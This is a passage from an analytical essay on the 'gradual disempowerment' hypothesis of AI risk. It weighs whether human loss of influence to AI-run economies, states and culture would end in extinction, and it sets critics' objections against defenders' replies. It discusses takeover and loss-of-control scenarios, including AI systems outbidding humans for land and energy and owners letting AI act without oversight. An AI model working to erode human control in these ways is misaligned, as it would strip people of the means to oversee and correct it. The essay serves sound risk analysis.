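# Does gradual disempowerment end in catastrophe? The objection that the final step is missing

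## What the gradual disempowerment account says about how it ends

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about how artificial intelligence could ruin humanity's future without any AI system setting out to do so. It holds that people lose influence over economies, states and cultures little by little, as firms, governments and individuals hand over to AI the work and decisions that people used to handle. Most earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk describes an AI takeover, in which power-seeking AI systems deliberately seize control from humans, usually quite suddenly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, treats the gradual accounts as a new class of scenario, in which the threat arrives in increments. These accounts are also systemic, meaning that they explain the danger by the incentives and interactions of whole institutions, without needing a single hostile machine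 to plan anything.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, introduced the concept in January 2025. That July, they presented the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. This was a position paper, a format for defending a view rather than reporting an experiment.

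Kulveit and his co-authors intend the argument to hold even if engineers succeed at intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what the person or organisation directing it wants (some authors call this "single-single alignment"). Each system could follow its instructions while the economy or the state drifted away from human interests. They also apply the word "alignment" to institutions, so that an economy is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want.

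### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

A government that has to defend a territory and pay its bills needs soldiers who will fight, skilled workers, and taxpayers who mostly pay voluntarily. Soldiers can refuse orders, workers can strike, and taxpayers can make collection very expensive. So the government has reasons to educate these people and keep them reasonably content, whatever its rulers think of them. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, trace public schooling and wider political rights partly to this dependence. They point out that the dependence is weaker in "rentier states", which live largely off oil or similar revenue. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics there, and rulers can use the revenue to keep elites and the army loyal.

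If AI did most of the work, tax revenue would come from the profits of AI systems, and autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would do much of what soldiers and police did. The government would lose its practical reasons to invest in its citizens, and citizens would lose their leverage. A strike puts no pressure on anyone when nobody needs the strikers' labour, and the authorities might be able to predict a protest and stop it before it grows. Elections could continue. But "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests that the need for willing citizens has done more than elections to keep states tied to human interests, and that people underrate this need because they have never seen a state without it.

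The gradual disempowerment account makes parallel arguments about the economy and culture. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. Firms sell coffee to people because people have money, and people have money mainly because they work. In culture, ideas and customs have always needed human hosts, and a belief that badly damaged the community holding it tended to disappear with that community.

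The full argument has six claims, which in condensed form run as follows.

1. Large systems such as economies and governments at present give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from human wishes.
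4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively and widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can aggravate trouble in the rest. A company can spend its profits on lobbying for rules that increase its profits.
6. If the systems go wrong together, people will probably end up disempowered, meaning that they cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. With enough disempowerment even staying alive may become unfeasible, and this would be an existential catastrophe.

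Kulveit and colleagues argue that the systems depend on one another, which would make the process harder to stop because fixing one system can weaken people's influence over another. For example, the state could make up for lost wages by taxing AI profits and sharing out the proceeds. They argue that citizens living on these payments would lose the influence they had over the state as taxpayers, while the state would gain power over them.

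*Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction to the problem from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sketches why people would start handing control to AI. A financial firm deploys AI traders that beat its human rivals, or a politician wins an election with AI advisers. These early adopters gain power, which encourages their competitors to copy them. The loss of control becomes apparent later, perhaps when a company board overrules its AI systems and the share price falls because the systems had the better strategy.

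### The sixth claim

The first five claims describe how people lose influence. The ending depends on the sixth, which Kulveit and colleagues state with varying confidence. They write that misalignment across several systems "would likely" culminate in disempowerment, that self-preservation and sustenance "may" be lost, and that the outcome "would be" an existential catastrophe. It is slightly unclear whether that outcome is the disempowerment or the loss of the means to live, but their abstract identifies the catastrophe as "the permanent disempowerment of humanity". Large-scale death is a further possibility.

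The executive summary of *Gradual Disempowerment* states that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". The same sentence gives three reasons: the disempowerment would be global, it would be permanent, and human flourishing takes substantial resources. The paper does not expand on how these fit together, but a natural reading is that a global loss of influence would leave nobody elsewhere to carry on or help, and a permanent one would leave people no later chance to regain control and repair the damage. On this reading, resources matter because people need a good deal of land, energy and industry to live well, and a world run for other purposes would have to set these aside for them when they could no longer insist on it.

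The six authors use "could plausibly" to describe what might happen, and they give no probability or date for extinction. They do speak of a "substantial risk", but of eventual disempowerment.

The introduction to "Gradual Disempowerment" offers some historical support for the final step. Governments have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide even though they relied on human participation. But because every such system needed people to run it, people kept some influence over it, and it eventually collapsed if it failed to support basic human needs. AI that took over the human roles could remove this limit. The argument is that worse outcomes would become possible, and it doesn't predict how badly any particular society would fare.

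### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss and go through both for the economy, culture and the state.

Relative disempowerment means that people stay well off in absolute terms but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. The share of GDP that goes to human labour tends toward zero, while investments, redistribution or a basic income keep households comfortable. Economic growth looks excellent, but more and more of the activity behind it serves AI operations, such as enormous computing facilities used for goals unrelated to people. In politics, crime and petty corruption might fall and public services improve. Citizens still vote, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems what to enact, how to draft it and even what the existing law is. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares the cultural outcome to the position of many Indigenous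 peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider distribution than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states.

Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. In the economic version, they struggle to afford necessities in a world that looks rich, because AI systems compete with them for scarce resources. In the political version, the state treats its people as threats or inconveniences. In the cultural version, some ideologies can spread without human followers and so can do people more harm.

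The word "absolute" is easy to misread, because most of the people it describes are still alive. One economic variant likens them to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and sheltered by a system they neither understand nor influence. Another possibility is a culture too fast and strange for humans to follow or benefit from. Absolute disempowerment therefore covers both starvation and a well-fed life without freedom. "Gradual Disempowerment" presents it as a more extreme version of the same transition. Whether comfortable people would eventually fall into poverty is a separate question.

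### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risks in 2002 as threats that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions cover extinction and also a future in which people survive but can never achieve most of what they could have.

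The 2025 argument relies heavily on this second possibility. Kulveit and colleagues cite Ord when they say that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential, even if quality of life did not fall. They also quote Bostrom's 2002 list of risks, which included the risk that evolutionary development would slowly erode humanity's potential or core values.

These definitions depend heavily on permanence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) accepts that growing dependence on AI could disempower people without any acute disaster, even amid material prosperity. It counts this as existential only if the loss of agency is permanent and no realistic way of restoring it remains. A society that had delegated nearly everything but could still revise the arrangement would not qualify.

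People would have lost control, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines, at the scale of humanity, as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine which future people live in. This is broader than getting one's way on particular questions. Humanity has no central authority or explicit list of objectives, so its goals emerge from markets, culture and the spread of ideas. Many small delegations to AI, each sensible on its own, could therefore erode that capacity.

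### Four end states

"Existential catastrophe" covers such different situations that an argument that establishes one may do little to support another. Four end states in particular need to be distinguished.

Under power concentration, a few people hold nearly all influence and the rest of humanity has lost it. How bad this is depends a great deal on what those few want and how long their rule lasts. Kulveit and colleagues note that existing debate often focuses on this danger, and they add the possibility that a great deal of power passes to AI systems at the expense of humans generally. The limiting case is total disempowerment, in which no human has meaningful influence, not even owners and rulers, whether or not humanity survives.

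Permanently curtailed potential is the form of existential catastrophe in which people survive, possibly in comfort, but humanity can never achieve most of what it could have. Total disempowerment or a lasting concentration of power could cause it.

Writers do not always separate disempowerment from extinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which collects scenarios from the literature and estimates their economic cost, lists a 2025 paper by Dung under human extinction, with a cost of about $540 trillion. Dung defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity is permanently unable to determine its own future, and says extinction is its most likely form, so the listing may be fair to Dung's own view. But the definition alone would also fit a world of eight billion prosperous people with no say in anything, which a reader could not tell from the table's label.

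Mass death means that a large part of humanity dies but some people survive. If the survivors rebuild, even an unprecedented disaster is not an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki have a separate category, irreversible civilisational collapse, for cases where survivors permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable future. Those cases count as both mass death and permanently curtailed potential.

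Extinction means that no humans remain. It differs from mass death in more than the number of victims, because people live in many places under very different conditions, and some could adapt to circumstances that killed most others. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore analyse extinction separately and ask, for any proposed route to it, why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

### How much of the paper is about the ending

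The January 2025 text has between eighteen and nineteen pages before its references. Roughly ten describe how people lose influence over the economy, culture and states, and how losses in one area contribute to losses in the others. About a page and a half describes absolute disempowerment, in fourteen paragraphs across three sub-sections. The rest is the summary, introduction, proposed remedies, related literature and conclusion.

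Two paragraphs in that page and a half, about two hundred words together, describe ways people could lose the physical means to stay alive. Both are in the part on the economy. Most of the other paragraphs concern freedom, comprehension and the ability to take part in decisions. The word "extinction" occurs once in the authors' own argument, in the summary sentence with "could plausibly". Otherwise it appears only in their review of other people's work, where they report predictions by Dan Hendrycks and Andrew Critch, and in the title of Bostrom's 2002 article.

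Kulveit and colleagues argue at length for only one of the four end states, permanently curtailed potential. In their January abstract, they go as far as an existential catastrophe through permanent disempowerment and do not mention extinction. They kept the same ending in the abstract for ICML.

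## The objection that the final step is asserted, and the general replies

A reader can accept the first five claims of the gradual disempowerment account and still reject the sixth, that losing influence leads to catastrophe. People could lose their influence permanently without anyone dying or even becoming poor. Critics conclude that Kulveit and colleagues assert the final step without arguing for it.

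The objection combines three gaps, which need separate answers.

1. Most people could lose their influence while a few owners and rulers kept theirs.
2. People could lose their influence and go on living well.
3. A disaster could kill a great many people without killing everyone.

A defender who predicts extinction has to close all three, since extinction would kill the owners and rulers too. A defender who predicts only a permanently curtailed future can leave the last one open, but still has to show that the loss would be permanent and would deprive humanity of most of what it could have had.

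### From most people to everyone

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic agreed that societies probably serve human interests partly because they need human labour. But the critic expected that replacing this labour with AI would lead to a frightening concentration of power among humans, or else a more ordinary takeover by misaligned AI. The critic's main reason was that companies today mostly work for their shareholders, and people are happy to buy shares, even though many shareholders have very little idea what their companies are doing. If AI systems ran the companies, the shareholders would presumably still receive the profits and could spend them as they liked. The critic thought something else would have to go wrong for the shareholders to lose out too, but was unsure what that would be. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, also finds little argument in the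 paper that all humans would be disempowered if AI systems were aligned.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales reaches a compatible conclusion about AI takeover. He distinguishes several senses in which humanity could lose power and finds that the most radical ones require AI systems to become extremely powerful. He considers the case for expecting such systems speculative, so more work would be needed to show that radical disempowerment is likely. Takeover is a different route from gradual disempowerment, but on either route the claim that everyone would lose power requires a lot of support.

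Estimates of the risk can hide this gap by combining different outcomes. Another participant in the same discussion gave about 40% to a category that covered gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy. Power concentration could account for most of that 40%. It might be dreadful for billions of people, but a dictator who holds on to power has a reason to prevent human extinction, because he wants to survive himself.

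### From influence to welfare

People without influence are not always badly off. Small children control no resources and have no say in policy, but they do well if their parents are decent. Kulveit and colleagues accept something similar when they describe relative disempowerment, in which households stay comfortable. So a defender of the final step needs to explain why people would be treated worse over time, or argue that comfort without influence is itself a catastrophe.

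Writers on AI takeover face the same question. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and includes as a separate premise that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith notes that one can question this premise. His definition of existential catastrophe loosely follows Ord's, but he also considers a simpler one, on which humanity's potential is worth as much as the best future still open to it. On that definition, whether disempowerment is a catastrophe depends largely on which futures count as "open" to people who cannot choose among them. If AI-run institutions happened to treat people wonderfully, a very good future might remain open, even though the people enjoying it had no part in securing it.

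Carlsmith also points out that if the definition of existential catastrophe depends on the expected value of the future, bad news alone could count as one. If astronomers discovered that the universe is much smaller than they had thought, the expected value of the future would fall even though nothing had happened to anyone. With disempowerment, a gloomier forecast about institutions could similarly be mistaken for the loss of a good future. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about their own categories, noting that a low estimated chance of recovery does not establish that a collapse is irreversible.

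Their test for existential disempowerment, a permanent loss of human agency, also leaves open a question of value. They represent agency as a number between 0 and 1, but stress that the scale is uncalibrated and does not settle how influence is distributed among people. A world with one all-powerful family and a world where everyone has a weak vote could both score somewhere in the middle. Deciding which is worse requires a judgement about whose influence matters, which evidence about automation cannot provide.

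### From mass harm to extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki's pathway-and-barrier approach requires any extinction argument to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would fail. In their illustrative sequence, a hazardous process has serious effects in the world, the effects spread widely, and attempts to intervene fail. A civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and the outcome becomes existential only if preservation and recovery also fail. Each transition in the sequence needs its own argument, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

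If machines were outbidding people for farmland, a defender of the gradual disempowerment argument would have to explain why governments did not reserve land for food when prices rose, and why no group managed to grow its own food outside the market. The defender would also have to explain why people did not find cheaper ways to eat, and why nobody had set aside seeds, tools and knowledge that survivors could use. These barriers differ a great deal between countries. Jedlička thinks the gradual accounts are weakest on the intervention barrier, because in them a society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

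In a slow decline, a population can lose the ability to replace itself while billions of its members are still alive, and Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this from extinction. Concluding that extinction will follow requires assumptions about biology, the technology that remains and what people do in the meantime. A claim about extinction also needs a time horizon, since a species that is safe for the next century may still die out later.

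The same analysis includes a formula that helps to locate the gradual route:

P(existential outcome) = p × (1 − q) + r

Here p is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and q is the probability that humanity avoids every existential outcome if that catastrophe happens. With invented values of 10% for p and 95% for q, the first term, p(1 − q), is 0.5%. r is the probability of reaching an existential outcome without any such catastrophe. Permanent disempowerment through slow institutional change belongs in r, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dropping r means assuming it is zero.

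So critics who show how well humans survive disasters have not addressed r. A defender who makes a good case for a large r may still have given no reason to expect extinction, because r can consist entirely of worlds in which everyone is alive.

Probably nobody could fully meet the pathway-and-barrier standard for a technology and a society that do not exist yet. The standard can also mislead if readers break the route into many steps, assign each a modest probability and multiply them as if they were independent, because steps can share causes. For example, a public that has lost the ability to intervene in the economy may, for the same reasons, have lost the ability to organise its own food supply. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying their probabilities this way, and they say that blocking one pathway leaves the others to be examined.

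### The request for one complete story

The critic who doubted that shareholders would lose out asked only for something like an existence proof, which in mathematics shows that at least one object of a certain kind exists. For gradual disempowerment, this would be a simple, even caricatured scenario in which every step feels plausible. It had to end with AI systems colonising the stars according to values that no human endorses, while the remaining humans slowly starve. A scenario that ended with rich shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians in charge would not count.

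The critic asked specific questions about the missing steps. How did the shareholders lose their purchasing power? Why did no politician win an election by pointing out that people were starving while the economy built gold statues to AI gods? If the media had persuaded a tenth of the population to prefer the statues to food, why did the other nine tenths not notice and protect themselves? The critic could imagine answers to some of these questions, but could not find answers that would all hold in the same world. The critic admitted that this position was far from airtight, and recalled that a concrete story in another essay had made a related danger, AI systems escaping control, seem at least vaguely plausible.

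A good story of this kind would let critics point to the step they disbelieve, which is hard to do when the account is given only in terms of "incentives" and "drift". It would not show that the outcome is likely. A detailed scenario is always less probable than the general outcome it illustrates, because each added detail could turn out to be false. But Kulveit and colleagues say only that disempowerment "could plausibly" lead to extinction, and one believable scenario is about enough evidence for that claim.

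One of the paper's authors replied, noting that the co-authors might not agree. The reply accepted many of the critic's points but did not supply the story. The author could imagine serious disempowerment without a takeover even if none of the critic's background assumptions completely failed, and thought the assumption about legal rights for AI systems mattered most and would start to fail first. The author also conceded that the relationship between gradual disempowerment and takeover "isn't very fleshed-out in the paper", and was interested in the subject largely because they thought gradual disempowerment makes a takeover more likely, much as a race between AI developers does.

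This concession offers a way to complete the final step. If people have handed over their armies, factories and laws to AI, a system that does seek power has less to overcome. The ending is then an AI takeover, and a defender can use the existing arguments about why a victorious AI might kill people or leave them to die. But the argument now requires a misaligned AI, which Kulveit and colleagues wanted to do without. Gradual disempowerment becomes a condition that makes another catastrophe more likely, so a defender doesn't have to show that it would cause one by itself. That may well be the most defensible version, though a reader who already worries about takeover should be careful not to count the same deaths under both risks.

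### Moving the problem somewhere else

Jan Kulveit answered critics more generally in a February 2025 essay, *Shell Games and Flinches*. He complains that critics keep the problem out of view, like the pea in a shell game, by moving it to whichever system is not under discussion or by handing it to future AI.

For example, someone might say that people without wages will still be able to eat because the state will tax AI profits and share out the money. If asked why the state would do this, they might say that voters will insist. Voters need reliable information to do so, and perhaps they will pay for it with money from the state. Each answer relies on a system that is itself in question, and the last relies on the first. On the gradual disempowerment account, the economy, the state and culture weaken together, so anyone who argues that one of them will protect another has to show that it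 will still be working well enough to do so.

This is a fair reply to critics who think that people would keep their influence, but it gives less support to the final step. Even if every critic is dodging the question, it does not follow that anyone starves. Defenders can also dodge, by explaining a failure in one system with an assumed failure in another. Asked how shareholders lost their money, they can blame a hostile state, and asked why the rulers allowed this, they can say that the culture had changed. Critics who request a complete story are partly asking defenders to stop doing this and describe the economy, the state and culture in the same year.

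Intent alignment would seem to make it possible for future AI to solve the problem. A participant in the online discussion of the paper argued both sides. The optimistic argument is that people don't want terrible things to happen, so if an aligned AI tells them a disaster is coming, they will naturally ask what to do about it, and the AI will answer. The pessimistic argument is that satisfying unwise people's preferences does not make them wise. Some people would prefer not to question their religion or upset the status quo, and an AI that respects this is doing what they want even if they end up miserable or dead. Developers could instead build AI that makes people wiser. But that AI would be steering its users, so they would not really be in control, and its developers would have to get it right the first time.

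### Survival as the claim that needs defending

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, in effect asks what would keep people alive, rather than what would kill them, as critics do. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, his commentary on the paper, he calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario even if alignment to users and developers succeeds, and judges it "unlikely that humans survive it for long".

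His economic reason is that most humans would be so outclassed that they could not produce enough to justify the physical resources needed to sustain them. He agrees with the paper that people would lose their leverage as workers. He also expects them to lose the ability to rebel physically, which he thinks is the most important check missing from the paper's account.

He also adds a seventh claim to the original six, that owners would increasingly set up AI systems to act on their own, because an owner who insisted on approving decisions would lose to one who did not. If he is right, this helps to close the gap between disempowering most people and disempowering everyone, since the owners would have formal title to systems they no longer directed. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post makes the related point that national leaders can start a patriotic race for AI much more easily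 than they can control one, and that people close to the technology already deceive themselves, to some extent, about how much they personally decide.

He relies heavily on comparisons to argue that lost influence leads to death. When one group of people or one species was far weaker than another, he says, things mostly went badly for the weaker side. Monkeys survive, in his view, because many humans want them to and humans are currently rich enough to act on that wish. A balance of power between AI systems would not protect humans, just as the balance of power between human nations does not protect monkeys.

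These comparisons support the claim that the weaker side suffers, but they give less support to the claim that it goes extinct. Many conquered peoples lost their land and most of their population but still have descendants. Humans have driven many species extinct without hating them, usually by taking their habitat, but other species survive on farms and in cities and nature reserves. Monkeys also did not make humans, whereas people would make the AI systems. Assuming intent alignment, those systems would try to do what their users want, and nearly all of those users want to stay alive.

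Mowshowitz's remarks about surplus raise another difficulty. He says that today's institutions serve people rather badly, but that there is so much wealth to spare that even a terrible job is good enough. An economy run by AI could be far richer. If people need only a small share of the wealth to survive, the institutions could become much worse and still leave enough. Mowshowitz therefore has to hold that competition would use up the surplus, or that nobody who controlled it would choose to spend it on humans. He plainly expects this, but how quickly competition would consume the surplus is an empirical question that the analogy with monkeys does not settle.

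He allows for one way out, which is to ask very capable AI systems how to prevent gradual disempowerment. He thinks this "could work" if those systems were really aligned, though he would not want it as the main plan. He worries that someone will take an irreversible step first, such as releasing powerful systems to everybody.

### Predicting the end without the steps

When critics ask for details, people who worry about AI sometimes reply with an analogy to chess. An amateur playing a master can be confident of losing without being able to predict any of the master's moves. Perhaps a bad end for humanity is predictable in the same way.

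The chess prediction works because the amateur knows that the master wants to win and is good at it, that under the rules the master's win is the amateur's loss, and that there is a long record of such games. The argument has some force when applied to a hostile superhuman AI, which would at least resemble the master in wanting something and being good at getting it. But Kulveit and colleagues do not identify an opponent who is trying to defeat humanity.

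Mowshowitz quotes a response to the paper in which the economist Tyler Cowen raised a version of this objection. Cowen argued that a single person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but that societies hardly ever unite against an individual. He saw no good argument that AI systems would collude against humans either, and thought lasting checks and balances far more likely. Mowshowitz replies that the paper never relies on collusion. He thinks competition among AI systems makes things worse, because then no AI is in charge either, and nobody can stop what he calls the "thermodynamic God" from putting the atoms that people need to some other use.

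The joke relies on a different kind of prediction, one that doesn't require an opponent. A house that nobody maintains will become uninhabitable. Its owner can know this without knowing whether the roof or the pipes will fail first, because very few arrangements of bricks and timber make a house, and without repairs the weather will eventually turn it into some other arrangement. Humans likewise need a fairly narrow range of temperatures, a breathable atmosphere and a great deal of food to survive. If powerful processes reshape the planet with no regard for these conditions, we should expect to lose them.

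But the prediction about the house assumes that nobody repairs it. Under intent alignment, billions of people would have AI systems trying to look after them, and some of these people might own a great deal. Anyone predicting catastrophe therefore has to explain why these efforts would fail. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, suggested a possible reason in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The resources that support one person could instead simulate perhaps millions of virtual beings, who might seem more sympathetic and morally superior, so keeping a "legacy human" might come to look irresponsible. This would give the system a reason to stop supporting people even if nobody hated them. The suggestion is also specific enough for a critic to challenge by asking who would have come to believe this and why the people who disagreed could not stop them.

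Medicine provides a better comparison than chess. Raymond Douglas, another co-author, wrote *Disempowerment spirals* with Owen Cotton-Barratt in April 2025. It describes threats that damage the capacity to respond to them, which includes working out what is wrong, doing something about it, and getting others to cooperate. One example is HIV, which breaks down the immune system until the patient dies of an infection that would otherwise have been minor. Before there were treatments, a doctor could predict the death with some confidence without knowing which infection would cause it.

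On this analogy, a population unable to notice problems, act on them or coordinate would eventually succumb to something. The doctor, however, had seen other patients and knew that the world is full of germs, whereas nobody has seen another disempowered humanity. People would still face pandemics, wars and shortages, but capable AI systems might deal with these for them, much as a sterile room protects a patient without an immune system. Whether the systems would do so is again the question of whether people who lose influence also lose welfare.

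Douglas and Cotton-Barratt partly avoid this difficulty by arguing that the point of no return usually comes well before the end, when people still have considerable power but too little to contain the threat. They conclude that "endgames" matter less than they appear to. Mowshowitz makes the same distinction and quotes the researcher known as Davidad, who put an irrecoverable loss of control 1 to 5 years away and extinction 10 to 20 years away. If that is roughly right, people who wait to see what would cause extinction before they act will act after control has been irrecoverably lost.

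This seems to be sound advice about when to act, but as an answer to the objection it assumes part of what the critics dispute, because how alarming a point of no return is depends on what follows it. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt say that some spirals leave their victim alive but permanently weakened, and that they "don't have a tight argument" for their broader view that most existential risk has this form.

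### Who has to prove what

The critics think anyone who predicts extinction has the burden of proof for each of the three gaps and for permanence. Mowshowitz places the burden on anyone who predicts survival, because keeping people alive takes resources and he sees nothing that would reliably provide them. Kulveit's demand is narrower. He says critics who expect some institution to step in must show that it would still work when the others had stopped.

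Humanity's long record of survival comes entirely from a period in which economies and states needed people, so it does not clearly favour the critics. The defenders have no record of a world that does not need people either. Neither survival nor extinction is therefore the obvious default assumption.

A more workable rule is that stronger claims need more support. To defend their prediction of an existential catastrophe through permanent disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues need to argue for its permanence and for the value of what people would lose, but they don't need to argue that there would be mass death. Their remark that extinction is plausible needs at least one scenario that survives questioning. Mowshowitz makes the stronger claim that humans would probably not last long, so he also needs a reason to think that such scenarios are common among possible futures, and some indication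 of what he means by "long". Critics who say that people without influence would be safe need to support that claim as well, because they too are predicting how institutions would behave in a situation that nobody has observed.

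## People priced out of food, land and energy

The most specific ending Kulveit and colleagues describe is the economic form of absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford to stay alive.

The main mechanism is competition for scarce resources such as land, energy and raw materials. A field can grow wheat or hold solar panels for a data centre. If the data centre's operator earns more per hectare than the farmer, the operator can offer the landowner a higher rent. The farmer then has to charge more for wheat or give up the field. Bread gets more expensive even while machines make software and furniture cheaper. If AI systems also use these resources more efficiently than people do, there is more economic pressure to take the resources out of human use.

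Kulveit and colleagues add that markets might stop supplying some necessities. Fertiliser plants and grain ports have high fixed costs, so they need a lot of customers. As people's share of spending shrinks, investors might close these facilities or convert them to serve AI operations. Goods that take a lot of resources to make would first become more expensive, and some necessities would later become effectively unavailable. Goods that mainly take thinking to produce could still be abundant, so people might have drugs for pleasant states of mind and virtual worlds full of AI characters while struggling to afford food.

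Market withdrawal looks less dangerous than outbidding, because people with money can usually find a seller, and cheap AI labour should make it easier to produce food in small quantities. But losing large-scale suppliers would raise prices, which could make things worse for people who were already short of money.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws this route as a flowchart that ends with people unable to afford basic survival needs. The flowchart includes no probabilities. Chin expects society would have to manage the risk mainly at the later steps, because nearly everyone wants the useful AI at the start.

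### The return of Malthus

Kulveit and colleagues cite nobody for the outbidding mechanism, but economists had already worried about something very similar. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until there is only just enough food, so better farming leads to a larger population without making people richer. Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, speculate about how to save humanity from a "Malthusian destiny" that might follow AI with superhuman intelligence.

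Machines could multiply far faster than people. An owner can copy an AI system whenever the copy would earn more than its chips and electricity cost. Each copy adds to demand in the same land and energy markets that people depend on for food. The copying stops only when those inputs become so expensive that another copy wouldn't be profitable.

Korinek and Stiglitz use housing as a milder example. Suppose machines can produce more of everything except land, and wages keep pace with the price of manufactured goods. Workers can still be worse off, because rich owners take the best locations near the city centre and workers move to cheaper housing at the edge, where they spend more time commuting. If land becomes the main limit on production and has no good substitute, landowners receive a growing share of income.

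They also consider workers whose best efforts are worth less than their cost of living. Employers can't hire these people at a very low wage, because someone who can't afford to eat can't keep working. Unless the state provides basic services, the workers have neither a job nor a way to support themselves. *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018), a set of slides for a January 2018 conference, puts people and "artificially intelligent agents" on the same footing in one economic model. The slides list a "Malthusian race" and the question of ownership among the model's topics.

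Automation doesn't always make scarce goods more expensive. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with one good that machines make ever more cheaply and another in fixed supply, such as land. The rent on the fixed good rises only if total spending on the automated good falls. If the automated good's price halves and buyers buy three times as much, they spend more on it and have less left to spend on land. Song ran simulations with three assumptions about how quickly buyers tire of the automated good. In the model's units, the price of the scarce good fell by 3.7 under the first assumption, stayed the same under the second and rose by 7.1 under the third.

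These results describe a hypothetical economy. Song used generative AI extensively to derive them and says the proofs still need a final manual check. In Song's model, the automated sector uses none of the scarce good, but real data centres occupy land and use a great deal of electricity. A boom in automated goods could therefore raise energy prices directly, even in the case where rents fall in the model.

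### If people own the machines

Tom Davidson objects that people could lose all their wages without losing their income. By default, humans own the data centres, the robots and the land. If AI systems receive no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to people. If they do receive wages, Davidson expects competition between copies to push those wages down to the bare cost of running each copy. The Malthusian argument therefore applies to AI systems too, and they would have very little to spend on anything else. If they still earned a lot, governments could tax their income at more than 50% and give the money to humans.

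On this view, a data centre that outbids a farmer for land is used on a person's behalf. Someone might still go hungry, but because other people wanted the land for something else. Davidson expects wealth to become severely concentrated among humans, but doesn't expect humans in general to run out of money.

Owners might also keep their share without any skill of their own. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument from the blog No Set Gauge, on which AI takes over all work, including starting companies. Everyone then has access to roughly equally good AI investment advice, so everyone earns the same return. A family that owns a millionth of the world's capital before the transition still owns a millionth afterwards. The economy may have grown enormously in the meantime, so the family would be very rich. (A family that owned nothing would still own nothing.)

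The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more general version of this idea, called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from game theory. In the board game Hex, an extra piece never hurts the player who has it, so the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win. If there were one, the first player could put a piece anywhere and then use the same method.

Christiano assumes that people with aligned AI can copy rivals in a similar way. If an unaligned AI could use some plan to gain lasting influence, people with similar resources and equally capable AI could use a corresponding plan to gain about as much. People who begin with 99% of the world's resources should therefore end up with around 99% of the influence. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has applied this to gradual disempowerment, arguing that owners whose AI agents are aligned and competitive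 don't need to understand the new economy, because their agents can understand it for them and protect their share.

This is a strong objection to the claim that people would be priced out by default. But the assumption can fail even if everybody has equally good AI. To copy a machine's strategy, people may have to save as much as it does, and those who live off their capital will see it grow more slowly than a fund that reinvests everything. Christiano has also worried that people will hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

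Another problem arises when one side minds disaster more than the other. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* shows this with a small game. Player A values its own win at 3 and a win for player B at 2. Player B values its own win at 3 and a win for A at 0. Both value a joint loss at 0.

A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both players. If A passes, B gets the same options, but the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

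B would press the button, because 60% of 3 is 1.8 and 50% of 3 is 1.5. A can work this out in advance. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A, and passing is worth 1.2, which is 60% of the 2 that A gets if B wins. Surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. A could have copied B's strategy, but that would have been a mistake because A had more to lose from mutual ruin.

People need food and a habitable planet, so they might be in A's position if they faced AI systems or reckless rivals that needed neither. But the game is about conflict, and ordinary bidding in a market with secure property rights gives nobody a way to ruin everyone. The game therefore weakens Davidson's objection less than it weakens the broader claim that people could always protect their interests.

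### What happened to the landowners

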